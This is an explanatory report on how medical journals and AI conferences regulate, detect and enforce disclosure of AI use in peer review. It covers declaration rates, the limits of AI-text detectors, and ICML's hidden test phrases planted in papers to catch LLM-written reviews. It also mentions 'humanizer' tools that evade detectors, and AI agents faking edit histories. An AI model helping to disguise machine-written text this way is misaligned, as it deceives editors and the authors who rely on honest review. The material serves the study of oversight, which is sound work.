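Medical journals rely on reviewers to report their own use of AI, much as they rely on authors to report payments from industry. Some publishers have asked about AI use on their forms since 2023, and very few people report any.

### From bans towards conditional permission

In 2024, 78 of the top 100 medical journals had guidance on AI in peer review, according to a count described in AJMC's *How Medical Journals Are Grappling With AI in Peer Review* (2024). Of those, 46 prohibited AI and 32 allowed limited use under conditions such as disclosure. Nearly all the journals with a ban gave confidentiality as a reason, since the company behind a chatbot may keep or train on the text a reviewer pastes in.

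That count is now out of date. According to Journal Metrics (2026), a study in *Learned Publishing* found that 24.5% of high-impact journals revised their policies on AI in peer review between March and August 2025. AJMC placed Elsevier among the stricter publishers in 2024, but Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* (2026) now lets reviewers use AI to improve the language and structure of a report or to search the background literature. Reviewers may not upload any part of the manuscript, and they should use only private tools, which do not keep, share or learn from what people type in. They should name the tool and their reason for using it in the comments to the authors, unless they only checked spelling or grammar.

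These conditions are hard to satisfy together. Elsevier tells reviewers not to put any information from a manuscript into an AI tool. Panda (2026), in *Using AI in peer review with confidence*, explains for the publisher that reviewers may use AI to tidy up a report as long as they leave out confidential content. But a useful report discusses the paper's methods and findings, so a reviewer who asks a chatbot to polish one will usually give it some of that information. A reviewer who honestly declares this use could then be admitting a breach of confidentiality.

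Panda also quotes Elsevier's head of generative AI policy, who says the company is working on AI features for reviewers inside its own editorial systems. If those systems kept a log, editors could check declarations against it.

JAMA Network, which publishes JAMA and a dozen other journals, remains stricter. RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026) reports that JAMA Network's August 2026 rules still forbid reviewers from entering a manuscript into an external AI tool. Authors may use AI to draft or translate text or to search the literature if they list the software, its version, the dates of use and how they used it in their acknowledgments. They may not use it to generate references or to write opinion pieces and letters to the editor. NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026) notes that the publisher now explains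 its prohibitions.

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which produces the standard conflict-of-interest form, lets each journal decide whether reviewers may use AI. Under ICMJE's *Use of AI by Reviewers*, reviewers should follow the journal's policy or ask permission, and disclose any AI use to the journal. Only the editor is therefore certain to be told, whereas Elsevier reviewers also disclose their AI use to the authors.

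### How many people declare

Three publishers have released figures on AI use. Two counted what people declared, and the third, the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR), ran an AI-text detector, which estimates from the wording alone whether a machine wrote a text.

| Publisher | Period | Method | Authors | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAMA Network, 13 journals | September 2023 to May 2025 | Declarations | 2.7% of 82,829 manuscripts | At most 0.9% at any journal |
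| BMJ Group, 49 journals | April to November 2024 | Declarations | 5.7% of 25,114 manuscripts | Not studied |
| AACR, 10 journals | 2024 | Detector | 23% of 11,959 abstracts | 4.8% of 7,211 sets of comments |

Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues analysed the JAMA Network forms in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*. The share of manuscripts with declared AI use rose from 1.6% to 4.2% over the study period. In a later count of more than 105,000 manuscripts, the share had reached nearly 6% by October 2025, according to Awesome Capital's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026). Perlis, who edits a JAMA Network publication on AI, thinks the true figure is much higher but says, "We simply have to trust authors to be honest".

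Since April 2024, BMJ Group, which publishes *The BMJ*, has required authors to answer a question about AI use. AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, in *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, found that 1,431 manuscripts declared using AI, 87% of them to improve the writing.

Their conference abstract gives 31% as the share of European submissions that declared AI use and 1% as the share from Oceania, but these are almost certainly shares of all declarations. If 31% of Europe's 6,523 submissions had declared AI use, that would be about 2,000 declarations, more than the total from all regions. Read as shares of declarations, the percentages imply that about 7% of European submissions and 2% of those from Oceania declared AI use, which matches the odds ratio in the same abstract. The Scholarly Kitchen's *How the AI Debate Has Changed in Just a Few Short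 Years* (2025) repeats the 31% as a disclosure rate.

Some authors may not disclose AI use because they are unsure what counts. JAMA Network and Elsevier both exempt grammar checks, but Elsevier asks authors to declare tools that substantially change sentence structure, and a single chatbot request can both correct grammar and restructure sentences. Others may not disclose it because they expect editors to trust them less if they do. AlFayyad and colleagues mention both reasons in their preprint, *Authors self-disclosed use of artificial intelligence in research submissions*, and conclude that mandatory questions "may have only limited value".

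The JAMA Network data give authors some reason to worry that declaring AI use will hurt their chances. Manuscripts that editors rejected or authors withdrew before review were more likely to include an AI declaration than those that journals accepted or sent back for revision. Editors may have counted the declarations against these manuscripts, but authors with weaker papers may also rely on AI more.

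The AACR data can't show whether editors are biased against disclosed AI use. Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, found that editors rejected papers with AI-generated text more often before review, which The Scholarly Kitchen takes as a sign of such bias. But Evanko and Di Natale identified the text with a detector, and most of these authors had not disclosed any AI use. The notes on Evanko's talk in Science Integrity Digest's *Peer Review Congress Chicago* (2025) add that the comparison is confounded by lower quality.

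### How many of the users declare

A low declaration rate could mean that few authors use AI or that many who use it don't declare it. The AACR study helps to distinguish these explanations because the association requires authors to declare AI use and has also scanned their text. Evanko and Di Natale's detector flagged almost no text from before ChatGPT's release, so few of its later flags should be false positives. However, it could not distinguish between passages that AI had written, translated or edited.

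Science Integrity Digest reports Evanko as saying that fewer than 25% of the authors whose AI use the tool detected had disclosed it. If that held for 2024, when the tool flagged 2,749 abstracts, more than 2,000 of them had no disclosure. The Scholarly Kitchen reports only that fewer than 25% of authors disclosed AI use, which changes the meaning. Because the tool flagged 23% of abstracts, a disclosure rate just under 25% among all authors could mean that nearly everyone who used AI disclosed it.

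If a publisher releases only the share of papers that declare AI use and the share that a detector flags, dividing the first by the second gives an upper limit on the proportion of flagged papers that declared it. The true rate is lower if some of the papers with declarations were not flagged, and the difference can be large. In *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026) scanned 7,251 articles that JAMA Network Open published between January 2022 and March 2025. The detector flagged 195 articles, and 15 articles disclosed help from an LLM with the writing. Dividing 15 by 195 gives 7.7%, but only six of the 15 were flagged, so the true rate was 3.1%.

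The 3.1% figure probably understates how honest these authors were. The journal did not ask about AI until August 2023, well into the study period. Wolfrath and colleagues searched the acknowledgments for the names of particular models, so they would have missed an author who thanked "an AI tool", and nearly a third of declarations in the BMJ Group data named no tool. Before ChatGPT existed, their detector flagged up to 2.2% of each month's articles, so a fair number of the 195 may be false positives. By March 2025, though, it was flagging 11.3% of articles, far more than that error rate can explain.

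Disclosure of AI use is also rare in published papers generally. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) reports that a team at Peking University found explicit disclosures in 76 of more than 75,000 papers published since 2023, although 70% of the journals had clear rules on the subject.

### Why surveys can't be set against these figures

In the Frontiers survey, 53% of respondents had used AI for peer review at least once, while 0.9% of reviewers at JAMA Network Open declared AI use on a form that covers a single review. The difference therefore doesn't show that nearly all reviewers who used AI lied about it.

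Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 reviewers write ten reviews each, and that 53 of them use AI for two of the ten. AI then plays some part in 106 of the 1,000 reviews, or about 11%. If half of those 53 reviewers used AI only to summarize the paper and wrote the report themselves, a detector would find machine-written text in about 5% of all the reviews, close to the AACR's 4.8%. The AACR's figure can therefore be consistent with the survey's.

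Self-reported AI use can also be lower than detected use. *Peer review in the age of AI*, an article from the publisher Springer Nature, cites a *Nature* survey of over 5,000 researchers in which only 8% had used AI to draft a manuscript. The AACR's detector, however, flagged 23% of abstracts. A paper usually has several authors, any of whom may have used a chatbot, and the detector also picked up translation and editing, which respondents may not have counted as drafting. The survey and the detector also covered different people and fields.

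The AACR's reviews are a better comparison for JAMA Network's than the survey is, since both figures are shares of reviews. If JAMA Network's reviewers behaved like the AACR's in 2024, roughly 5% of their reviews would contain AI-generated text, and at most about one in five of those would have come with a declaration, even at the journal where declarations were most common. This estimate is rough, because cancer researchers may use AI more or less than other medical reviewers, but the gap between use and declaration is still much smaller than in the comparison with the survey.

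### Asking about something forbidden

JAMA Network forbids reviewers to put manuscripts into a chatbot and asks them on its form whether they used AI. A reviewer who broke this rule and answers yes admits a breach of confidentiality under their own name to an editor who may later judge their papers. Answering no carries almost no risk, because nobody checks.

Reviewers who followed the rule also answer no, so the form gives editors nearly the same answer whether the ban works perfectly or fails completely. The few who say yes probably used AI in a permitted way, such as correcting their English, or had not read the rule. Perlis and colleagues suggest that the ban may explain why so few reviewers declared AI use. They also found that reviews with a declaration arrived after 12.6 days on average, compared with 11.8 for the others. If the people who declare are mostly light users, this comparison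 is weak evidence about whether AI saves reviewers time.

People admit more when they are anonymous. In the anonymous survey after ICML 2026, 22.5% of reviewers under a ban said they had used an LLM. Computer scientists may use LLMs more than doctors do, and the survey again counted people, so the gap between 22.5% and 0.9% exaggerates the effect of anonymity. Still, a publisher would learn more about how many of its reviewers use AI from an anonymous survey than from a signed form.

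The question may still be worth asking, because some people refuse to lie and because it reminds reviewers of the rule when they submit. If an editor later finds proof that a reviewer broke the rule, the editor can also act on the false statement.

JAMA Network's latest rules for authors may have the same side effect. Authors were more likely to declare AI use for letters to the editor and opinion pieces than for original research, with odds about 1.6 and 1.4 times as high. Wolfrath and colleagues' detector also flagged invited commentaries more often than any other type of article, at 6.7%. The publisher now forbids using AI to draft opinion pieces and letters, so declarations for them will probably fall sharply, whether or not authors stop using it.

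The opposite approach is to allow AI and require everyone to state whether they used it. Jackson, Williams and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors* that the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* and its sister journal *JCI Insight* now print an AI disclosure statement in every paper. They write that there should be no "penalty" for using AI. An author who has used it can no longer leave the statement out, and has less to lose by being truthful.

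### What happened after the AACR banned AI in reviewing

The AACR's journals prohibited generative AI in peer review in late 2023. Evanko and Di Natale scanned reviews from before and after the ban, so they can see whether reviewers changed their behavior, which they could not learn from a declaration form.

Detections in reviewers' comments fell in the last quarter of 2023 and then started to climb again. The size of the fall is unclear because Evanko and Di Natale's abstract reports a drop of more than 50% but gives the counts as 46 and 34, a drop of 26%. The percentage might refer to the share of reviews, but then the number of reviews would have had to rise by about half in one quarter. That seems unlikely, since the journals received roughly 1,800 sets of comments a quarter both before ChatGPT and in 2024. One of the figures is probably a mistake.

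The difference matters because, with counts this small, a fall from 46 to 34 could easily be chance, while a fall of more than half would be hard to explain by chance.

Detections fell after the AACR's ban, but the drop did not last. In 2024 the detector flagged 348 sets of comments, an average of 87 a quarter, nearly twice the number just before the ban. Evanko and Di Natale conclude that journal policies "can have a limited impact". They had no similar journals without a ban to compare with, so detections might have risen even faster without it. Some reviewers may also have kept using AI but reworded its output, which would make the ban look more effective than it was.

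The pattern is what one would expect if nobody enforced the rule. The announcement may have reminded reviewers that manuscripts are confidential, or made them wonder whether editors would check. The abstract mentions no penalty for any reviewer, and the scan was research on several years of reviews. A reviewer who used a chatbot in early 2024 and heard nothing had little reason to stop.

### PREreview and the cost of an honest label

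The review platform PREreview makes its reviews public, so staff and readers can look for patterns across a person's reviews. In October 2026 it expanded its policy to deal with undeclared and mass-produced AI reviews. Sansing writes that PREreview wants to make AI use clear "without being punitive".

PREreview now puts an "AI-supported review" label near the top of any review with declared AI use. It also places the review in the public domain and leaves it off the reviewer's ORCID record, an online profile where researchers list their work. The platform allows AI use, but failing to declare it breaks the code of conduct. Staff investigate suspected cases, such as several long reviews with the same structure in a short time, and act on what they find. Sansing does not say what the penalties are.

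Withholding the ORCID entry is well targeted at prolific reviewers who want a long list of publications, since reviews written with AI help no longer add to it. But reviewers who conceal their AI use keep the credit, so the policy will work only if staff catch enough of them.

They have a better chance than an editor with a single report, because a burst of near-identical reviews is evidence that doesn't depend on anyone recognizing machine-written prose. A reviewer who publishes one review a week and varies the format would be much harder to spot.

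PREreview does not ask people to declare occasional help with grammar or style. Sansing explains that such declarations could bias readers against reviewers who prefer not to write in English. The exemption protects the people most likely to be harmed by an undeserved AI label, but people who used a chatbot for more than grammar could also claim it.

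## Declarations checked with AI-text detectors at ICLR and NeurIPS

The AI conference ICLR makes its reviews public, as PREreview does, but its rule for 2026, announced in August 2025, required reviewers to disclose any use of an LLM, even for grammar. The rule also covered area chairs, who oversee the reviews of a group of papers and recommend decisions. Reviewers could use an LLM to improve a review's wording. Letting it write the whole review risked two further breaches of the conference's code of ethics, because reviewers were responsible for any falsehoods in their reports and pasting an unpublished paper into a chatbot could breach confidentiality. Violations could lead to desk rejection, in which organisers turn down the reviewer's own papers without judging their merits.

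That is a heavy sanction, but the organisers did not explain in the announcement how they would find out who had broken the rule.

### The 21% estimate

By November 2025, authors were complaining that some ICLR reviews looked machine-written, including one with 40 questions. The researcher Graham Neubig offered a bounty for an analysis of the conference's papers and reviews, and Pangram, which sells an AI-text detector, took it up. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, reports that the detector classed 15,899 reviews as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half of all reviews. Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI* (2025) gives the total as 75,800 reviews of 19,490 papers. Reviewers had an average of five papers each to review in two weeks, which Bharath Hariharan, the senior programme chair,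 said was far more work than in earlier years.

Pangram's detector sorts texts into five categories, from fully human-written through three degrees of AI editing to fully AI-generated. As a control, the company ran it on ICLR's 2022 reviews, which predate ChatGPT. It wrongly labeled about 1 in 1,000 of them as lightly AI-edited and 1 in 10,000 as heavily AI-edited, and labeled none as fully AI-generated.

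Emi also found that reviews containing more AI text were longer and gave higher scores. Emi concludes that reviewers were letting the LLM judge the papers, since polishing a reviewer's own words should not change the score. That is plausible, but reviewers who use LLMs may differ from those who don't. For example, someone with little time or expertise might both score generously and need help filling out a report.

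### Why ICLR treated a flag as a sign of quality

ICLR's organisers responded the next day by threatening to reject the papers of reviewers who posted very poor reviews with false claims or invented references. They said they would use detectors only for triage and would rely on area chairs and senior area chairs to identify the bad reviews.

*A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* describes how the organisers eventually handled LLM-generated reviews. They ran two detectors on all 76,139 reviews and emailed area chairs a list of those that both detectors classed as entirely LLM-generated. The organisers asked area chairs to weigh this as one aspect of a review's quality, much as they would if a review were far too short. Reviewers whom area chairs repeatedly flagged for low-quality work would lose their place in the reviewing pool.

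This choice was reasonable because the rule allowed LLM use, so a flag did not by itself show that a reviewer had done anything wrong. The organisers considered detectors far from perfect, and they did not want to penalise reviewers who made sound judgments but used an LLM to write them up. They also could not have people investigate 76,000 reviews. Area chairs already had to read the reviews and decide how much to rely on them, so the flag needed no separate procedure. A mistaken flag on a careful review would probably do little harm, because the area chair could see that the review was careful.

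But this left the disclosure rule largely unenforced. Reviewers had to disclose all LLM use, so a flagged review was evidence of a violation only if it had no disclosure. The retrospective contains no sign that the organisers checked flagged reviews for disclosures. It also gives no figures for how many reviewers disclosed LLM use, how many reviews both detectors flagged or how many reviewers lost their place.

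ICML's organisers took stricter action the same year, desk-rejecting 497 papers because reviewers had broken the conference's LLM rules (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). Their evidence came from hidden test phrases rather than a detector.

ICLR's organisers did punish authors when the evidence was clearer. They used software to look up the references in every submission and rejected papers that cited nonexistent documents. The software made many mistakes, such as flagging a reference to a foreign-language paper because the authors had translated its title into English, so at least three people checked each flagged submission before any rejection. Authors could also appeal. Anyone can search for a document and confirm that it is missing, but an area chair who doubts a detector's result can only reread the review.

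### How far detectors can be trusted

Pangram advertises a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, and it also did well in an independent comparison of four detectors. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), by the University of Chicago economists Jabarian and Imas, proposes that an institution first cap false positives, for example at 0.5% of human writing, and then compare how much AI text each detector catches within that limit. According to Chicago Booth, Pangram was the only detector that met the paper's standard on the main measures for all four AI models tested. The paper also recommends regular audits, because results will change as AI models and the tools for disguising their output improve.

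These tests concern text written by either a human or a machine, but many reviews mix the two. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) studied such mixed reviews in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*. They started with 3,499 reviews from 2013 to 2017, before LLM chatbots were available, and had LLMs produce reviews of the same papers with varying amounts of human input. This gave 50,156 reviews, on which they tested five detectors. The table shows how often the two commercial detectors classed a review as "AI" rather than "Mixed" or "Human". The AI-assisted reviews in the table are the harder ones in the collection, which came from newer models and more varied instructions.

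| How the review came about | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| LLM wrote it from the paper and the reviewing guidelines | 97.0% | 96.0% |
| LLM wrote it with extra advice on good reviewing | 99.3% | 95.8% |
| LLM expanded on a human reviewer's main points | 92.6% | 89.4% |
| LLM polished a human reviewer's text | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Human reviewer wrote it unaided | 0.0% | 1.0% |

The fourth row matters most for a conference that lets reviewers polish their reports with an LLM but not write them with one. Saha and colleagues calculate that a 3% error rate across the more than 75,000 reviews at NeurIPS 2025 would mean 2,250 wrongful accusations. That is an upper bound, because it assumes that every reviewer used an LLM to polish their report and none used one to write it.

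A flag is weaker evidence of a violation when violations are rarer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a conference with this rule receives 10,000 reviews, including 2,000 written by LLMs and 4,000 that reviewers wrote themselves and polished with LLMs. If the detector flags 98% of the first group and 3.1% of the second, it flags 1,960 reviews that break the rule and 124 that don't, so about 6% of the flags are wrong. If LLMs wrote only 200 reviews and the number of polished reviews stayed the same, the detector would flag 196 reviews that break the rule and the same 124 that don't, so 39% of the flags would be wrong.

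Requiring two detectors to agree, as ICLR did, should reduce the errors. If Pangram and GPTZero made mistakes independently, both would wrongly flag only about 1 polished review in 1,000, or four in the example. But their mistakes probably overlap, since both did worst on reviews polished with Qwen. Pangram wrongly flagged 5.5% of those reviews and GPTZero 9.2%, compared with 0.5% and 1.3% of reviews polished with GPT-5. An honest reviewer's risk of being wrongly flagged therefore depends partly on which chatbot they use.

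Saha and colleagues found that an LLM often adds points to a review when the reviewer attaches the paper, sets a generous word limit or doesn't ask it to keep the content unchanged. Of the reviews that gained content this way, Pangram classed around 20% as AI. A reviewer who meant only to tidy the prose could therefore break the rule without noticing.

Disguising AI text helps dishonest reviewers evade some detectors more than others. Saha and colleagues ran fully AI-written reviews through a commercial "humanizer", a tool that rewrites text to avoid detection. Pangram still classed 44.6% of them as AI and another 48.2% as mixed, while the three open-source detectors classed every one as human. The tool could also hurt reviewers who use it as a precaution. After it rewrote reviews that an LLM had only polished, GPTZero classed 65.6% of them as AI, up from 3%.

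Saha and colleagues conclude that organisers cannot enforce a rule that permits AI only for polishing. This is convincing if organisers penalise reviewers because of a detector flag alone, but they can also use a flag as a reason to examine a review more closely. Nihar Shah, one of the researchers, was ICML's integrity chair and had helped to develop the hidden-phrase method, so the team knew the alternative to detectors well. They also acknowledge that publicity about false positives gives guilty reviewers an excuse.

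Detectors are better suited to checking a rule that requires disclosure of every LLM use than a polishing-only rule. If a reviewer declares no AI use and the detector flags a review that an LLM had polished, the declaration was still false. However, Pangram classed 74.7% of polished reviews as human, so it would miss most undeclared polishing. GPTZero missed only 10.5% but also flagged some reviews written without AI.

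### What the 21% probably included

Saha and colleagues think the ICLR estimate may overstate how many reviews were fully AI-generated, because Pangram puts most reviews of mixed authorship in that category. By their figures, Pangram has a 3.1% error rate on reviews carefully polished with an LLM. Even if reviewers had polished all 75,800 reviews this way, these errors would account for about 2,350 of the 15,899 that Pangram flagged. An LLM presumably contributed content as well as wording to most of the rest.

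Some of those reviewers may have written down their main criticisms and had an LLM expand them, rather than submitting a review of a paper they had not read. The 21% is therefore better read as the share of reviews whose text came mostly from an LLM than as the share without human judgment. Reviewers had to declare both kinds of LLM use.

### ICLR 2027 asks for the draft

According to Hiemstra (2026), ICLR 2027 received 60,000 submissions, about three times as many as the year before. At the 2026 rate of just under four reviews per paper, they could require more than 200,000 reviews. ICLR tried to slow the growth by limiting each author to 20 papers and allowing only one from any group of authors without a qualified reviewer. The organisers described reviewers who delegate their work to AI as a closely related problem.

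ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* still permits limited use but requires much more than a declaration. The procedure has five steps:

1. The reviewer writes an assessment of the paper without AI.
2. The reviewer may then use an LLM to help with the final review.
3. The reviewing form asks about AI use. Anyone who used an LLM to generate or edit any part of the review must paste in the original assessment and the exchange with the LLM, including what they typed at every turn.
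4. The authors do not see the original, but senior area chairs and programme chairs may use it to check the review, and may also run detectors.
5. If an AI wrote the "original", or if it differs substantially from the final review, ICLR treats this as misrepresentation. The organisers may reject all the reviewer's papers or restrict submissions to future conferences.

The original assessment solves the problem that detectors could not solve in the polishing test, because a senior area chair who sees both versions can tell whether the LLM corrected the English or supplied the criticisms. The organisers can also run a detector on the original, which should contain no AI text. Detectors are much more reliable at telling unaided human writing from machine writing than at judging a mixture.

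However, this works only for reviewers who admit to using an LLM, since those who deny it don't have to hand anything over. The new rule also gives reviewers more reason to hide LLM use than a simple declaration did. An honest user must now write a full assessment first and copy out the conversation afterwards, which may cancel any time saved, while a dishonest one still saves hours. The organisers seem content for the rule to discourage LLM use, since they suggest that reviewers submit their original assessment directly and say they are "much more interested in your unedited thoughts".

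Organisers still have to rely on detectors to identify reviewers who conceal their LLM use. A determined reviewer could also have the LLM write rough notes, retype them with a few mistakes, and present them as the original. That takes more effort than ticking a box, and it leaves a lie on record in the reviewer's own words, which someone could later uncover.

Reviewing for ICLR 2027 took place in autumn 2026, and by early December the organisers had not reported how many reviewers declared LLM use or how many mismatches they had found. They published the ICLR 2026 figures only after selecting papers.

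ICLR is less strict with authors about AI-written prose. Its *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires every paper to include a section on AI use. Authors must declare AI help with tasks such as forming hypotheses, proving mathematical claims, implementing methods and interpreting results, but the policy only recommends declaring that an LLM drafted parts of the paper. Flagged prose in an ICLR paper therefore can't show that its authors failed to make a required declaration.

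### Where the detector decided

The chairs of the position paper track at NeurIPS 2026, another large AI conference, took the opposite view. Position papers argue for an opinion or a change of direction instead of reporting new findings. In *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track*, a June 2026 post on the NeurIPS blog, the chairs explained that authors could use AI in their research but had to write the paper substantially themselves. In the writing, AI could help only with copy-editing and similar minor changes. Authors had to state at submission how they had used AI and confirm that they had followed the rule. Reviewers had to promise not to write their reviews with AI, but the penalties the chairs announced in June fell only on authors.

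The chairs objected to AI-written arguments in this kind of paper because they thought these offered the research community little benefit and left reviewers to check whether the text expressed the authors' ideas.

They then ran Pangram on all 969 submissions, under an agreement that the company would keep no data. Pangram splits a document into windows, usually of 250 to 350 words, and flags a window if it estimates a probability above 0.75 that the window contains AI-generated text. A paper's score is the share of its windows that Pangram flags. Pangram flagged every window in 273 papers (28.2%).

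The chairs found this surprisingly high and compared it with other venues. Among 159 papers from the 2022 meeting of FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing whose papers resemble position papers, none had half or more of its windows flagged. In the 2025 position paper track, 8.2% of papers had all their windows flagged.

Large windows can exaggerate AI use, because a few AI-written sentences can lead Pangram to flag several hundred words. The chairs therefore repeated the analysis with windows of about 100 words. The share of papers scoring at least 0.9 fell from 42.7% to 12.7%, while the share scoring at least 0.5 fell only from 70.5% to 62.3%. They used the smaller windows for their decisions:

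| Pangram score | Further condition | Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | None | Rejected | 77 |
| 0.8 or more | An author had submitted several solo papers, at least one of them above this score, or had another paper desk-rejected | Rejected | 79 |
| 0.5 or more | Authors had declared no AI use or left out the declaration | Rejected | 22 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | None | Asked for evidence | 123 |

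The 178 rejected papers made up 18.4% of submissions, and their authors ordinarily had no right of appeal. The other 123, or 12.7%, faced rejection unless their authors could show how they had written the paper.

Some of these numbers are hard to reconcile. If 12.7% of papers scored at least 0.9, that would be about 123 papers, but the first row has only 77, and 123 is also the number of papers that scored between 0.8 and 0.9. Some of the highest-scoring papers may be in the second or third row because they also met those conditions, or one of the percentages may be wrong.

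The second row is the harshest. A paper could fail because one of its authors had another paper rejected, even if the other authors had nothing to do with that paper. The chairs used the same detector throughout, so one mistake about an author's work could have contributed to a second.

### What an honest declaration was worth

In the third row, the chairs treated the declaration as evidence. A score of 0.5 is not strong evidence of a violation by itself, but if a paper's authors declared no AI use, either the detector is badly wrong or the declaration is false. The chairs therefore rejected such papers at 0.5, while papers with some declared AI use were normally rejected outright only at 0.9.

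This seems to have protected many authors. About 600 papers scored at least 0.5 with the smaller windows, and the chairs rejected or questioned 301 of them. The other 300 or so must have declared some AI use, since otherwise they would have been in the third row. Admitting to AI use hurt people in the experiments on trust, but here it nearly doubled the score at which the chairs rejected a paper.

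Authors could not have responded to this incentive in 2026, because the chairs published the thresholds only after everyone had submitted. In future years they could, most easily by declaring light copy-editing whatever the truth. An author who had an LLM write the whole paper but declared only grammar correction would have been treated as honest unless the score reached 0.8. The rule punishes authors who deny using AI much more effectively than those who understate how much they used.

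### Tests on ten samples

The chairs ran two tests of their own. In the first, they had ChatGPT write ten position papers and checked them with Pangram. With 100-word windows, all ten scored at least 0.7, but only seven reached 0.9. With 50-word windows, none reached 0.9, so the chairs chose the middle size. On this evidence, three in ten papers written entirely by ChatGPT would fall outside the first row of the table, although most would presumably lead to questions.

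In the second test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 altered a 100-word passage from each of ten 2022 FAccT papers in 12 ways, ranging from proofreading to writing a new passage from a one-sentence plan. Pangram flagged the uses that the rule clearly prohibited and none of the edits that the rule allowed. When GPT-5.5 completed a partly human-written passage, Pangram never flagged it if GPT-5.5 had written 20% or less.

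The chairs acknowledge that ten is a small number. Ten correct results out of ten are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true error rate of up to about one in four. The test also used an OpenAI model, and in the larger study by Saha and colleagues, text polished by an OpenAI model produced the fewest false positives.

Rejecting a paper requires many flagged windows, however, so false positives are much less likely. A paper of 5,000 words has about 50 windows. If Pangram wrongly flagged 3% of polished windows at random, an innocent paper would have one or two flagged, and the chance of reaching 25 would be negligible. Saha and colleagues make this point about the NeurIPS rejections and say their own findings need not contradict the chairs' decisions.

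The mistakes may not be independent across windows, however. If an author's style or choice of chatbot confuses the detector in one window, it may do so in all of them. In the most extreme case, Pangram would misclassify either every window of a polished paper or none, and 3% of polished papers would fail. Even if all 969 submissions had been carefully polished human work, about 30 would have failed. Such errors could therefore explain only about a tenth of the 301 cases in which the chairs acted, but those papers would have been wrongly penalized. This estimate also leaves out heavier editing, such as restructuring paragraphs, which the chairs classed as borderline.

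### Objections and the burden of proof

The rejections caused an argument online, which Machine Heart's *When NeurIPS Flags Your Paper as AI‑Generated* traces to a Reddit user whose paper the track had rejected over a high score. Critics complained about circular reasoning, false positives and reliance on a closed-source tool. The charge of circularity is partly fair. The chairs checked the detector against papers from before ChatGPT and against AI-written samples, but for the 77 papers in the first row, the score was the only evidence that the authors had broken the rule.

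One critic ran Pangram on papers by the track's chairs and, according to Pulse Augur, got scores from 24% to 69%. The critic said these scores did not necessarily mean that AI had written the papers. The comparison is limited because scores depend heavily on the window size and on when the papers were written. Still, the chairs would have rejected, without appeal, a submission that scored 69% on their settings and declared no AI use.

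The chairs had anticipated some of these objections in their post. They accepted that "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes" was ambiguous and said this was why they had set high thresholds. They also accepted that authors might use AI extensively and still check every line. But readers can't distinguish those authors from careless ones, and the chairs thought it wrong for the research community to have to do the work of telling them apart. Authors who rely heavily on AI should therefore keep records.

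The 123 authors in the last row had until June 15, about two weeks, to provide evidence. They had to share an online copy of the paper with its version history and identify three versions: the text before any AI use, the text just after the largest AI edits, and the paper as submitted. They also had to show that the AI had added no new substance and that people had checked its changes. The chairs said they would consider equivalent evidence, and authors who did not want to appeal could withdraw. NeurIPS has not published how many of the 123 succeeded.

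Checking the version history is a much better test than reading the prose, because it lets the chairs distinguish a paper developed over several weeks in an online editor from one pasted in all at once. But the rule that authors accepted at submission did not tell them to keep a version history, so an innocent author who wrote the paper in an offline word processor could have no history to show.

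ICLR avoided this unfairness by telling reviewers about the draft in advance, but it collects drafts only from people who admit to using an LLM. NeurIPS asked for drafts from the people it suspected. A conference could combine the two by announcing that everyone must keep their drafts, then asking for them when a detector flags a text whose author declared no AI use. It would then need the detector only to decide whom to ask, and an honest reviewer who was wrongly flagged would lose a few minutes.

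Drafts and version histories will be harder to rely on as AI improves. An AI agent that can operate a word processor could write a paper in stages, with false starts and corrections, and leave a history much like a person's. For now, most people who use a chatbot to save time wouldn't want to go to that much trouble.

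## Hidden test phrases for reviewers at ICML and NeurIPS

The ICML 2026 organisers altered the paper files before sending them to reviewers, so that an LLM asked to review one would probably leave a mark in its answer. They used these marks to enforce a rule that reviewers had agreed to follow. Unlike an AI-text detector, this check doesn't depend on the reviewer's prose style.

### A choice of two rules

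ICML banned all LLM use in reviewing in 2025. While the chairs were planning the next conference, some senior researchers told them that such bans were unrealistic, and others warned that delegated reviews were reducing authors' trust in the process. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) describes the two anonymous surveys of past reviewers that followed. The first went to 1,100 people, and 150 replied. It offered two policies that both allowed some LLM use, and several respondents asked why a complete ban wasn't an option. The chairs then asked another 500 people to choose between a ban and limited use, and 74 replied. As reviewers, about 40% strongly preferred the ban and about 30% strongly preferred limited use. As authors, about half would have required the ban for their own papers.

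The chairs concluded that a single rule would alienate a large part of the field, so they adopted both. Reviewers under the limited-use rule could have an LLM explain a paper, find related work and polish their text, but not summarise or judge the paper. They also had to use a tool that does not train on what people type into it. The chairs admitted that they could not realistically enforce this condition and would have to trust reviewers.

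When reviewers and authors made the real choice, the ban was less popular than the survey had suggested. Kim and colleagues report that of the 16,824 reviewers ICML asked, 16.2% preferred the ban, 33.9% preferred limited use and 49.9% accepted either. Authors required the ban for 29.4% of papers in the main track. A survey with 74 replies can easily be off by ten points, but the gap is larger. People who care strongly about a ban were also probably more likely to answer the survey.

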